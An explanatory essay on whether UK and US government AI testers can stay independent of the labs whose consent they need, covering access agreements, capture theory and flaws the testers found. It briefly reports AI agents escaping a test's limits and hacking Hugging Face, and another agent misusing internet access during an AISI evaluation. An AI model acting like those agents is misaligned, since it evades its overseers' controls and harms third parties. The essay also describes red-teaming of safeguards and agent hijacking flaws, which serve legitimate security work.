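# Can government AI testers stay independent when labs decide what they may test?

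## What voluntary government testers are and what they need from the labs

Several governments run bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before their release. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They mostly test models from frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The testers look for abilities and flaws that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon.

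AISI and CAISI are voluntary government testers, meaning that they test a model only with the developer's consent and have no legal power to demand access. Critics suspect that a tester in this position will go easy on a lab whose next model it hopes to see. Defenders reply that testers with access keep ministers informed and find real flaws, which the labs then fix. They say a body shut out of the labs could do neither. Judging between these views requires knowing what the testers have to ask the labs for and what it would mean for them to lose their independence.

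### The British institute

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces AISI to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

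The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why ministers set up the institute. At the time, companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and nobody outside could verify the results. The companies' safety research followed no common standard. Some tests also require sensitive national-security knowledge that only governments hold. The institute would therefore run its own tests and research how to make AI safer. It would also share information between companies, governments and the public "on a voluntary basis".

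Ministers set the institute's limits in the same document. It "is not a regulator", it takes no responsibility for release decisions, and its tests do not certify any system as safe. Caution about certifying had a scientific basis, since the government accepted that tests may miss some of a model's capabilities.

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished the department, and under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought the new arrangement scattered AI policy so widely that it was unclear how much of it the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would oversee day to day. The move did bring AISI closer to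 the prime minister. In November its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned Burnham directly about the pace of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. AISI says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

### The American centre

The US government also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order by President Joe Biden. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. President Donald Trump's administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a shift from safety towards faster AI development was expected at the time, but the centre kept testing.

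CAISI is small and unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. It lost two directors in 2026, the first within days of his appointment, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the agreements it signed with labs that May use the name CAISI.

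### What the two bodies may do

AISI and CAISI have nearly the same formal powers. Araujo and colleagues list a lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining traits of the first AI safety institutes, in Britain, the US and Japan. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand a model, block its release or fine the company that made it. They can ask, test, advise and warn. They can also test models that are already public. CAISI, for example, published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. A lab's consent matters when it keeps a model on its own computers, and most of all before release, when the lab decides who gets to see the model.

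In September 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan told Parliament about new spending and security guidance but announced no right to test models (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). At the end of November, Burnham was still only asking the companies to be transparent, and he offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

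### One test from start to finish

Testers most want pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before the developer releases it. An access agreement sets what a tester may see, do and say. Such agreements are usually unpublished and not legally enforceable, but Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) outlines the ones CAISI signed in May 2026.

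Government testers can't start testing a new model until the lab offers it, and outsiders may not even know that the model exists. The lab chooses both when to hand it over and when to release it, so the lab decides how long the testers have before launch. If it hands over the model ten days before launch, the testers must drop any test that takes longer or finish it after the public has the model.

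The two sides then agree on terms for this test, such as which version of the model the testers get, which risks they examine and who sees the results. A standing agreement sets some of these terms in advance, though it can change. CAISI and its first two partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, renegotiated their agreements to reflect directives from the Commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to a NIST release reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

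Once terms are agreed, the testers usually get an interface through which they send the model questions and tasks while it runs on the lab's machines. The lab decides how much access to give. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that won't explain how to grow a pathogen may or may not know how. Testers can find out by using a version without safeguards. Under the CAISI agreements, developers "may provide" models with safeguards reduced or removed, but they don't have to. The testers also need the ordinary version, to check whether its safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them.

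Labs also choose whether to share information about training. Without it, testers can easily underrate a model because they do not know what the lab optimised it for or how to get the best work out of it. In 2023 the UK government listed the underestimation of models among the problems AISI might study. Testers can also overrate a model if the lab trained it on the questions they are about to ask. The AI Security Institute counts "privileged access" to companies' development approaches among its resources, but a lab that grants this access can also withdraw it.

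Testers have the most freedom during the tests themselves, which take days or weeks. They may run a large batch of questions automatically, have specialists try to get around the model's safeguards through conversation, or let it work as an agent, which means it uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. AISI measures, among other things, the length of hacking task that a model can reliably complete. By AISI's figures of May 2026, which Narayan cited to Parliament, that length had doubled every five months since late 2024. In the US, evaluators from other parts of government can join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can take place in classified settings. All these testers still depend on the lab's engineers, because only the lab can fix the problem when the connection fails or a usage limit cuts off a long task halfway.

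Testing has its own risks. In one of AISI's 2026 evaluations, an agent used internet access that AISI had deliberately left on to act in ways its operators had not intended. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. Narayan told Parliament that AISI was now tightening internet access and monitoring its evaluations in real time. A lab deciding how much to hand over has some reason to ask how securely the testers will handle it.

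After testing, the testers report to the lab, which can use the findings to fix the model before launch. The CAISI agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", so the lab also decides which fixes to make. The testers report to their own government too, sometimes about one model and sometimes about the whole field. AISI's directors told Burnham in the November letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

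The testers may then publish their own report, and the lab may describe their results in its system card, the document it publishes with a model describing its abilities, risks and tests. What the testers may publish about an unreleased model depends on what the lab has agreed to. The lab then decides whether to release the model, and the testers have no vote in that decision.

### Who takes part

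Five labs have agreements with at least one of the two bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The list of labs with British agreements comes from a 2026 article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a policy research centre.

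| Lab | Agreement with AISI | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Anthropic | Yes | August 2024, since renegotiated |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Yes | May 2026 |
| xAI | Not on the published list | May 2026 |

An agreement does not guarantee access to the next model. AISI went without access to the newest models for a time in September 2026. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan confirmed that AISI was now testing the latest generation, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". All five labs in the table are American or American-owned, so a British tester may need the US government's goodwill as well as the lab's. The US rules are also changing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier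 models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

### Capture, and what people confuse with it

A public body is captured when it serves the interests of those it examines instead of the public's. The term comes from the study of regulators, whose powers companies want to weaken. A body without such powers can also be captured, because a lab can benefit from its praise or its silence. This concern dates back to the institutes' founding. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues called the institutes' relationship with industry productive, but reported that some analysts saw it as a possible threat to the institutes' impartiality.

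Whether a lab has captured a tester depends on whether the tester would have acted differently if the lab had wanted something different. Closeness to the lab and agreement with it are not enough to show capture, because testers who never spoke to a lab's engineers would test badly, and a tester that finds little wrong with a model may be right. It is hard to observe from outside how a tester would have acted, so a single mild report proves very little.

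People often mistake a tester's weakness for capture. Suppose a tester discovers that a model will help its users make a nerve agent. It tells the lab and the minister, but the lab releases the model anyway. The public is no safer, even though the tester acted in its interest, because the tester had no power to stop the release. Granados Hernández, who holds a Google policy fellowship and admires AISI, concedes in her article for CEPA that the institute cannot impose decisions on governments or companies. This shows that AISI's power is limited, but not whose interests it serves. If a tester had a legal right to stop the release, one that had only been weak would block the nerve-agent model, while a captured one would find reasons not to.

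A tester may also come under political direction from its own government. CAISI is the obvious case to worry about. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP report carried by ABC News. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun to ask why. None of this shows that the labs silenced it. A government can have its own motives for keeping a finding quiet, such as hiding a weakness from a foreign rival or avoiding awkward questions about policy. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which makes it less likely that the company wanted it silenced, although a lab might also welcome a well-funded tester that it expected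 to be friendly.

Britain has a milder version of the same problem. AISI published its November letter because Burnham asked it to, on the day he called for an international agreement on AI, and the letter's warnings helped his case. The warnings may well be correct, but an institute that publishes at a prime minister's request might also keep quiet if asked, and AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has brought it closer to the prime minister.

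Political direction can also lead to capture. If a government wants to please its AI industry and presses its tester to be lenient, the labs get what they want without threatening to withhold a model. Some of CAISI's critics fear that its findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". A legal right to test models would do little about this pressure, because it would come from the tester's own superiors.

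## The argument that dependence on consent softens criticism

Critics of voluntary testing argue that a lab can influence a tester without threatening it, because the tester wants to see the next model. They fear that the tester will soften its criticism by delaying, anonymising, toning down or omitting it to keep the lab's cooperation. The lab doesn't have to ask for this, and the tester's staff may not notice they are doing it. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's early access to models as "a system of patronage" that depends on the good grace of American companies and perhaps of the US government.

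### What the critics say

The fullest early version of this argument is in *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. The institute's researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations in companies, universities and civil society, and to experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

The institute thought the voluntary system was already starting to fail six months after it began. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI pre-deployment access, but the institute cites press reports that three of the four had not provided it for their latest models. Labs that did give access usually withheld their training data. A lab could also give testers one version of a model and then use a different one in its products, which the institute calls a "bait-and-switch".

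In the interviews, many evaluators said that current tests suit companies better than they suit regulators or the public. Inside the large technology companies, commercial incentives favour tests of performance and of faults that would embarrass the company, even where other faults might do more harm to society. If government testers adopt these habits, labs will avoid some criticism even if nobody softens a report, because testers won't run the tests that could have led to it. The institute doesn't say how many evaluators held this view, and they were describing the whole field, including companies' own teams, so their testimony is not evidence that AISI has toned anything down.

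The Ada Lovelace Institute compares the arrangement to testing new drugs by standards that the drug company alone has set, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval. It wants Parliament to give AISI and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block releases. It has held this position since. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a British AI bill, one of which was who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). In July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). By then it credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, but objected that AISI still relied on the companies' cooperation and had no connection to anyone who could act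 on its findings.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, put the objection more bluntly in September 2026, just after Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. He wrote that an institute that relies on labs to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

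Lacking the power to demand access to models gives a tester a reason to soften its criticism, though the two are separate faults. A company that is offended by the criticism could withhold its next model, which it could not do if the tester had the power to demand it.

The problem is worst when the tester and the lab disagree. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when "public and company safety assessments differ". Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten gaps in Britain's system, including the lack of statutory access, a right to test without the developer's consent. In the US, critics object to CAISI's role as well as its lack of powers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact"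 in government, not as an independent evaluator.

Dependence on labs' consent gives testers a motive to soften their criticism, but they may resist it. Not every analyst who worries about this dependence thinks it has compromised the testers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that labs can stop cooperating with AISI at any time, yet it rates AISI's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes evaluation reports and makes its testing software freely available.

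### Theories of capture

The critics draw on half a century of work about how companies come to influence the public bodies that oversee them, often without naming that work. Most of it is about regulators, so only some of it applies to a body that makes no rules.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can subsidise an industry, keep new competitors out, hamper rival products or fix prices. Companies that stand to gain a lot organise to get these benefits, while each voter loses too little to make investigating worthwhile. In return, the companies give politicians votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was American states' weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many lorries, and where railways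 carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear from road competition.

AISI and CAISI cannot give labs most of what Stigler's industries wanted, since neither can license a lab or shut out its competitors. They can give a lab a mild report or stay silent, and some critics think a government test also lends a lab legitimacy. Stigler's point about unequal attention applies better, because a lab will study every sentence a tester publishes about its model, while hardly any members of the public will.

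Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) defines capture both narrowly and broadly. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. In the broad sense, special interests influence any form of state action, so the term covers a tester that only publishes findings.

One theory Dal Bó surveys, by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), fits voluntary testing surprisingly well. In it, a legislature relies on an agency to find out how cheaply a company can produce its goods. If the agency proves that costs are low, the legislature will cut the company's profits, so the company offers the agency a reward for reporting that it found nothing. The agency can hide evidence but cannot invent it. It does not need the power to make rules, because all its influence comes from what it reports. For a government AI tester, the hidden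 evidence would be of a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and the reward would be access to the next model.

AISI's situation differs in one respect from the one Laffont and Tirole describe. Their legislature acts on the agency's report, so the company has a great deal to lose from it. British ministers have no special power to keep an American model off the market, even after a damning report. A lab therefore has less reason to induce AISI to keep quiet than a monopoly has to silence the agency that informs its price regulator.

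Labs can also punish testers by withdrawing access. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella (2003) modeled what happens when interest groups can harass a policymaker who would otherwise choose good policies. The policymaker chooses good policies less often, even without a bribe. An honest tester could be in the same position if it feared losing the models its work depends on.

James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis had come to see the world as bankers did. People tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, those whose status they respect and those they know socially. This influence requires no bribes or threats, and it can also affect testers who don't make rules. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and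 Google. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It recommended safeguards against groupthink, such as having outsiders challenge the government's decisions on AI, though the committee wanted links with industry to continue. A legal right to test would not remove this influence, because testers who think like the labs would continue to do so.

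In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how companies can overwhelm American agencies with technical material. The agencies must consider the comments they receive on proposed rules, so companies can keep adding material until public-interest groups no longer have the resources to follow the argument. Government testers have no such duty and usually have too little information, so this tactic does not apply to them. But in both cases the company decides how hard it will be for officials to learn what they need. A lab that does not explain how it trained a model can later dismiss the testers' results as incomplete.

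### A worked illustration

A short calculation with invented numbers can illustrate when fear of losing access would matter. It does not estimate how AISI or CAISI behaves.

Suppose a tester examines one model in each round of releases, and that access to the models is worth V per round. V can include everything that makes access useful, such as flaws fixed and ministers warned. The tester cares somewhat less about later rounds, so it multiplies the value of each round by a discount d for every step into the future. The access it expects after the current round is then worth dV + d²V + d³V and so on, which adds up to dV/(1 − d). Finally, suppose that a harsh report ends access for good with probability p. The expected cost of the report is

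p × dV/(1 − d).

If V is 1 and d is 0.8, future access is worth 4. If p is 0.25, the expected loss from the harsh report is 1.0, or one round of access.

If the same total value comes from four labs in equal parts and only the criticised lab withdraws, the tester's expected loss falls to 0.25. If all four would withdraw together, it returns to 1.0. With statutory access, p is zero, so the expected loss is also zero.

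| Situation | Value at risk per round | Probability of loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, which withdraws for good | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Four labs, only the criticised one withdraws | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four labs, all withdraw together | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| One lab, which withdraws for a single round | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Statutory access | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the testers find a serious fault and judge that naming the lab and describing the fault plainly would do the public 0.6 of a round's worth more good than a vaguer report. A tester supplied by four independent labs publishes the plain version, because 0.6 is more than the 0.25 it stands to lose. A tester supplied by one lab publishes the vague version, because 0.6 is less than the 1.0 it stands to lose. The staff of both could be equally honest and have the public's interest at heart, but the one-lab tester softens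 its report because the lab can take away something that is good for the public.

This is the critics' argument in its most charitable form towards the testers, and it shows where the argument depends on circumstances. Labs compete, so a rival of the criticised lab has little reason to punish the tester and may welcome the report. That would put a tester with several suppliers in the 0.25 row. But some suppliers matter more than others, and a tester that cannot test the most advanced model will miss most of what it exists to find. If one lab accounts for 70% of the value, the tester loses 0.7 by criticising that lab.

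Something like a withdrawal by several labs at once happened in September 2026. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. The stated reason for the request was the American reviews, not anything AISI had published, so this was not a case of labs punishing criticism. But it shows that one government can cut off AISI's access to several labs at once. A British tester might therefore hesitate to publish something that would annoy Washington, even if every lab would tolerate it.

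The expected loss from a harsh report depends heavily on how long the lab withholds access. If the lab comes back after missing one round, the expected loss is 0.2, a fifth of what it would be if the lab never returned. The tester's own expectations matter too. With d at 0.9, future access is worth 9 and the one-lab tester's expected loss from a harsh report is 2.25, compared with 0.25 when d is 0.5. An institute that has built its staff and plans around years of access therefore has more to fear than a temporary project. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to TNW. If AISI's staff agreed with him, they would have less reason to be careful about criticising labs.

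The calculation also treats V as fixed, but softening criticism may reduce the value of the access it is meant to protect. Suppose half of that value comes from being able to tell the public plainly what the tests found. A tester that always softens its criticism then gets only 0.5 from each round, and it would lose half as much as the calculation assumes if the lab withdrew access.

The zero for statutory access assumes that the law works. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading models come from companies based in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A law might also force a lab to hand over a model without making its engineers cooperate.

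### What withdrawal costs the lab

The argument so far assumes that a lab loses nothing by withdrawing. Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that it does lose something, and that p, the chance of withdrawal, is therefore small. A lab that withdraws escapes future criticism, but it may suffer embarrassment, lose technical help and make binding rules more likely.

In another invented example, getting rid of the tester would spare a lab 3 units of harm. But the lab would suffer 1 unit of embarrassment from withdrawing and lose help worth another 1. Withdrawing would also raise the chance of a binding law by five percentage points, and since the law would do the lab 40 units of harm, that adds an expected 2. The lab stays, because withdrawing would do 4 units of harm and prevent only 3. If the lab becomes sure that no law is coming, the harm from withdrawing drops to 2, and it leaves.

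Withdrawing from testing is more embarrassing for a lab when someone draws attention to it. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models for testing. But when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the public learned of it from the *Financial Times*. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent". The British government did not criticise Anthropic, and a spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. This response may have been ordinary courtesy, but it is also what one would expect from a government that wanted to test the next model. If governments hesitate to complain when labs withdraw, withdrawal becomes less embarrassing.

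Labs do get technical help from outside testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described outside testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" in Granados Hernández's article for CEPA. AISI says developers keep working with it because its tests are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real risks. But a lab that drops one tester can still get some of this help from others. Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to comparable American organisations but not to AISI.

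That leaves the threat of legislation. Araujo and colleagues thought that the institutes' place in government had probably helped them to negotiate access, because companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. British ministers have kept open the possibility of a law but done little to bring one about. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers, but Parker (2025) complained in *Great public expectations* that the party had not proposed a bill eighteen months after winning the election. In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, defended voluntary testing and declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A few weeks later, with labs withholding models and pressure to legislate growing, he said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a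 bill", Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Labs could reasonably conclude that a British law was possible but not close. The threat did not stop Anthropic, which by the end of September had declined to submit a model for the second time in a few weeks, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, although the White House's request at least partly accounts for the second refusal.

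These consequences probably stop labs from cutting off a tester over a single unwelcome report, but they are less effective against smaller penalties. A lab that feels ill-treated can hand over its next model a week later than usual, answer the testers' emails slowly or keep back the version without safeguards. The press doesn't report any of this, and a lab can always blame a busy launch. Suppose a lab never withdraws, but responds to four out of five harsh reports by permanently reducing the value of its access by a quarter. For a tester with one supplier, the expected loss is 0.8 × 4 × 0.25, or 0.8. That is nearly as much as the expected loss from the one-in-four chance of losing everything, and the lab loses almost nothing by imposing it.

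### Three predictions

If testers soften their criticism for fear of losing access, evidence of this should appear in what they publish and in what labs do next. This implies three predictions that outsiders can check, at least roughly.

**Named criticism is rarer where a tester needs consent.** If dependence on consent softens criticism, a tester should be more willing to name a company and describe its faults when it needs nothing from that company. This can be tested by comparing reports on labs that grant access with reports on developers who let anyone download their models. Comparing reports on a lab's models before and after release would not work, because a tester that criticises a released model may still need access to the next one. CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek fits the comparison but is weak evidence, because an American agency has other reasons to be frank about a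 Chinese company, and models that anyone can download may really have weaker safeguards. Blunt reports on American or European developers of downloadable models, alongside vague ones on the labs that grant access, would be much better evidence.

If the argument is right, labs should withdraw or reduce access more often after a harsh report than after a mild one. A list of dates cannot settle this alone, because the White House's request in September would look like retaliation on such a list. And if the threat works, testers will rarely publish harsh reports and labs will rarely have anything to punish, so an absence of punishment could mean either that labs are tolerant or that testers have given in. The useful evidence is how labs responded when a tester did publish a harsh report. If they kept supplying models as before, then p is low and the fear is mostly unfounded.

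**Language grows milder over time.** If the critics are right, a tester's reports should describe similar faults in gentler terms as it learns what a lab will tolerate or comes to depend on the lab more. The calculation above predicts this only if p or V changes, since a tester with fixed values of both would be equally cautious in every report. Kwak's theory predicts a drift more directly, because shared outlooks take time to form. A fair check would compare how a tester described similar findings at different times, such as two models whose safeguards its staff had broken with about the same effort. Otherwise, milder language may only mean that the models have become safer. If the language used for the same faults has become harsher over the years, this part of the critics' case is wrong.

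## The argument that access by consent still beats having none

Defenders of voluntary testing point out that if the labs stopped cooperating, AISI and CAISI would get new models only when the public did. A tester that softens some of its criticism may still do more good than one that speaks freely about models it has barely examined.

AISI, CAISI, British ministers, OpenAI and Anthropic all defend access by consent, and Araujo and colleagues, who are outside the arrangement, support part of the case. The case depends on access-based influence, the effect a tester has on labs and ministers because it sees models and information that others do not. Defenders say that testers with access find flaws, which the labs then fix, and that a willing lab shows testers more than a law would require. They add that governments gain skills they would need for any later regulation, and that ministers get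 advice that does not come from the companies. Nearly all the evidence for these claims comes from participants, who have reasons to present the arrangement well.

### Flaws found and repaired

The best-documented examples date from 2025. On 12 September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what the two government testers had found in their systems.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other software to do tasks for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that a skilled attacker could have used, in some circumstances, to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws harmless, but they kept working and built an attack that succeeded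 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In the other project, AISI tested whether the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would stop people from using these products for biological harm. The work began in May 2025 and continued through both releases that summer, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, its enforcement of its rules, or the training of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack on the full system would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

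Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get around the safeguards of its model Claude. AISI and CAISI tested several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding vulnerabilities afterwards. One discovery exposed a class of weaknesses, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the testers found in total or how long repairs took.

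Later totals are vague. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, wrote that the work on biological safeguards with the two labs had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. DSIT (2026), the science department AISI then belonged to, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite those accounts for their figure of "dozens of vulnerabilities" found before release. Such counts are a poor guide to importance. Beaumont also reports that an exercise with the security company Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but that does not mean it did thousands of times as much good as the work on biological safeguards.

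The public knows about the 2025 repairs mainly from the labs. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are short notices that refer readers to the companies' websites for details. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the repairs held, or whether OpenAI ignored some of AISI's reports. But the labs' claims are specific, and both testers publicly endorsed them, which they would be unlikely to do if the labs had invented the repairs.

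### Would the labs have fixed them anyway?

OpenAI was already searching hard for flaws. Apart from AISI's work, it had put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. OpenAI also says it searches continuously for new ways outsiders could trick its agents with hidden instructions. Other groups tested ChatGPT Agent too. One of them, the non-profit FAR.AI, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, VentureBeat reports. FAR.AI also criticised the product for relying so heavily on monitoring that a failure there could undo the other safeguards. Anthropic runs public programmes that reward people for reporting flaws.

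With so many people looking, somebody would probably have found some of the flaws AISI and CAISI reported. But OpenAI had already tested and released ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found two flaws in it, and these were hard to exploit without experience of both ordinary computer security and attacks on AI agents. Anthropic similarly says that the public programmes produce many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

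Finding a flaw sooner has some value even if the lab would have found it later. If a tester reports twelve flaws, nine of which the lab would have found by itself within two months, the tester deserves full credit for three repairs and some credit for making the other nine up to two months earlier. How much the earlier repairs matter depends on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaws in that time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI uncovered would have been much harder for attackers to find without AISI's access and expertise. The access that makes a tester effective can therefore lead it to flaws that few criminals would have found soon.

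Governments add most where they know something that the labs do not. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic says it has deployed the filter and that early data suggest it works well. Much of the knowledge needed to tell a dangerous nuclear question from a student's is secret, so Anthropic could not have got it just by hiring experts. Unlike CAISI, the NNSA does not test models generally, but its cooperation with Anthropic was just as voluntary.

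Safeguards have improved unevenly since testing began. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to break their safeguards against certain malicious requests. The comparison does not separate AISI's contribution from the labs' own work. AISI had also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

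### What a willing lab will show

Defenders also claim that a willing lab will open up more of its systems than a law could specify. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let testers do much more than put questions to a finished model.

| What the lab shared | OpenAI, with AISI | Anthropic, with AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards still in development | Yes | Yes |
| Models with safeguards removed | Yes | Yes, and versions with partial safeguards |
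| Internal rules on what to block | Yes | Yes |
| A view inside the monitoring system | The reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The scores its filters gave to each attempt |
| Details of how the safeguards work | Yes | Yes, with a record of known vulnerabilities |

OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts so that AISI's staff could keep attacking without losing access, and it built special configurations in response to their earlier results. Someone drafting a law in 2023 could hardly have known to ask for these things, and a lab that resented the law could hand over only what it listed and refer every other request to its lawyers. AISI still gets unusual privileges because labs trust it. In the 2026 evaluation in which an agent misused its internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it says it can do as a "trusted testing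 partner".

But a law could set a minimum without stopping labs from giving more access. The defenders' argument works only if compulsion would make labs less generous overall. It might, if engineers began to treat the testers as opponents. Yet labs would still have a strong reason to be generous, because AISI and CAISI give them skilled help without charge. And although labs may consent to more than a legal minimum, they can also refuse access entirely, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

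The labs have been most open about their safeguards, which they want to strengthen anyway. They seem to have been less open about training. The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if labs explain their general methods and withhold details a rival would want. There are exceptions. AISI and Anthropic jointly studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can affect a model. In November 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share data and publish joint research with AISI, according to Beaumont.

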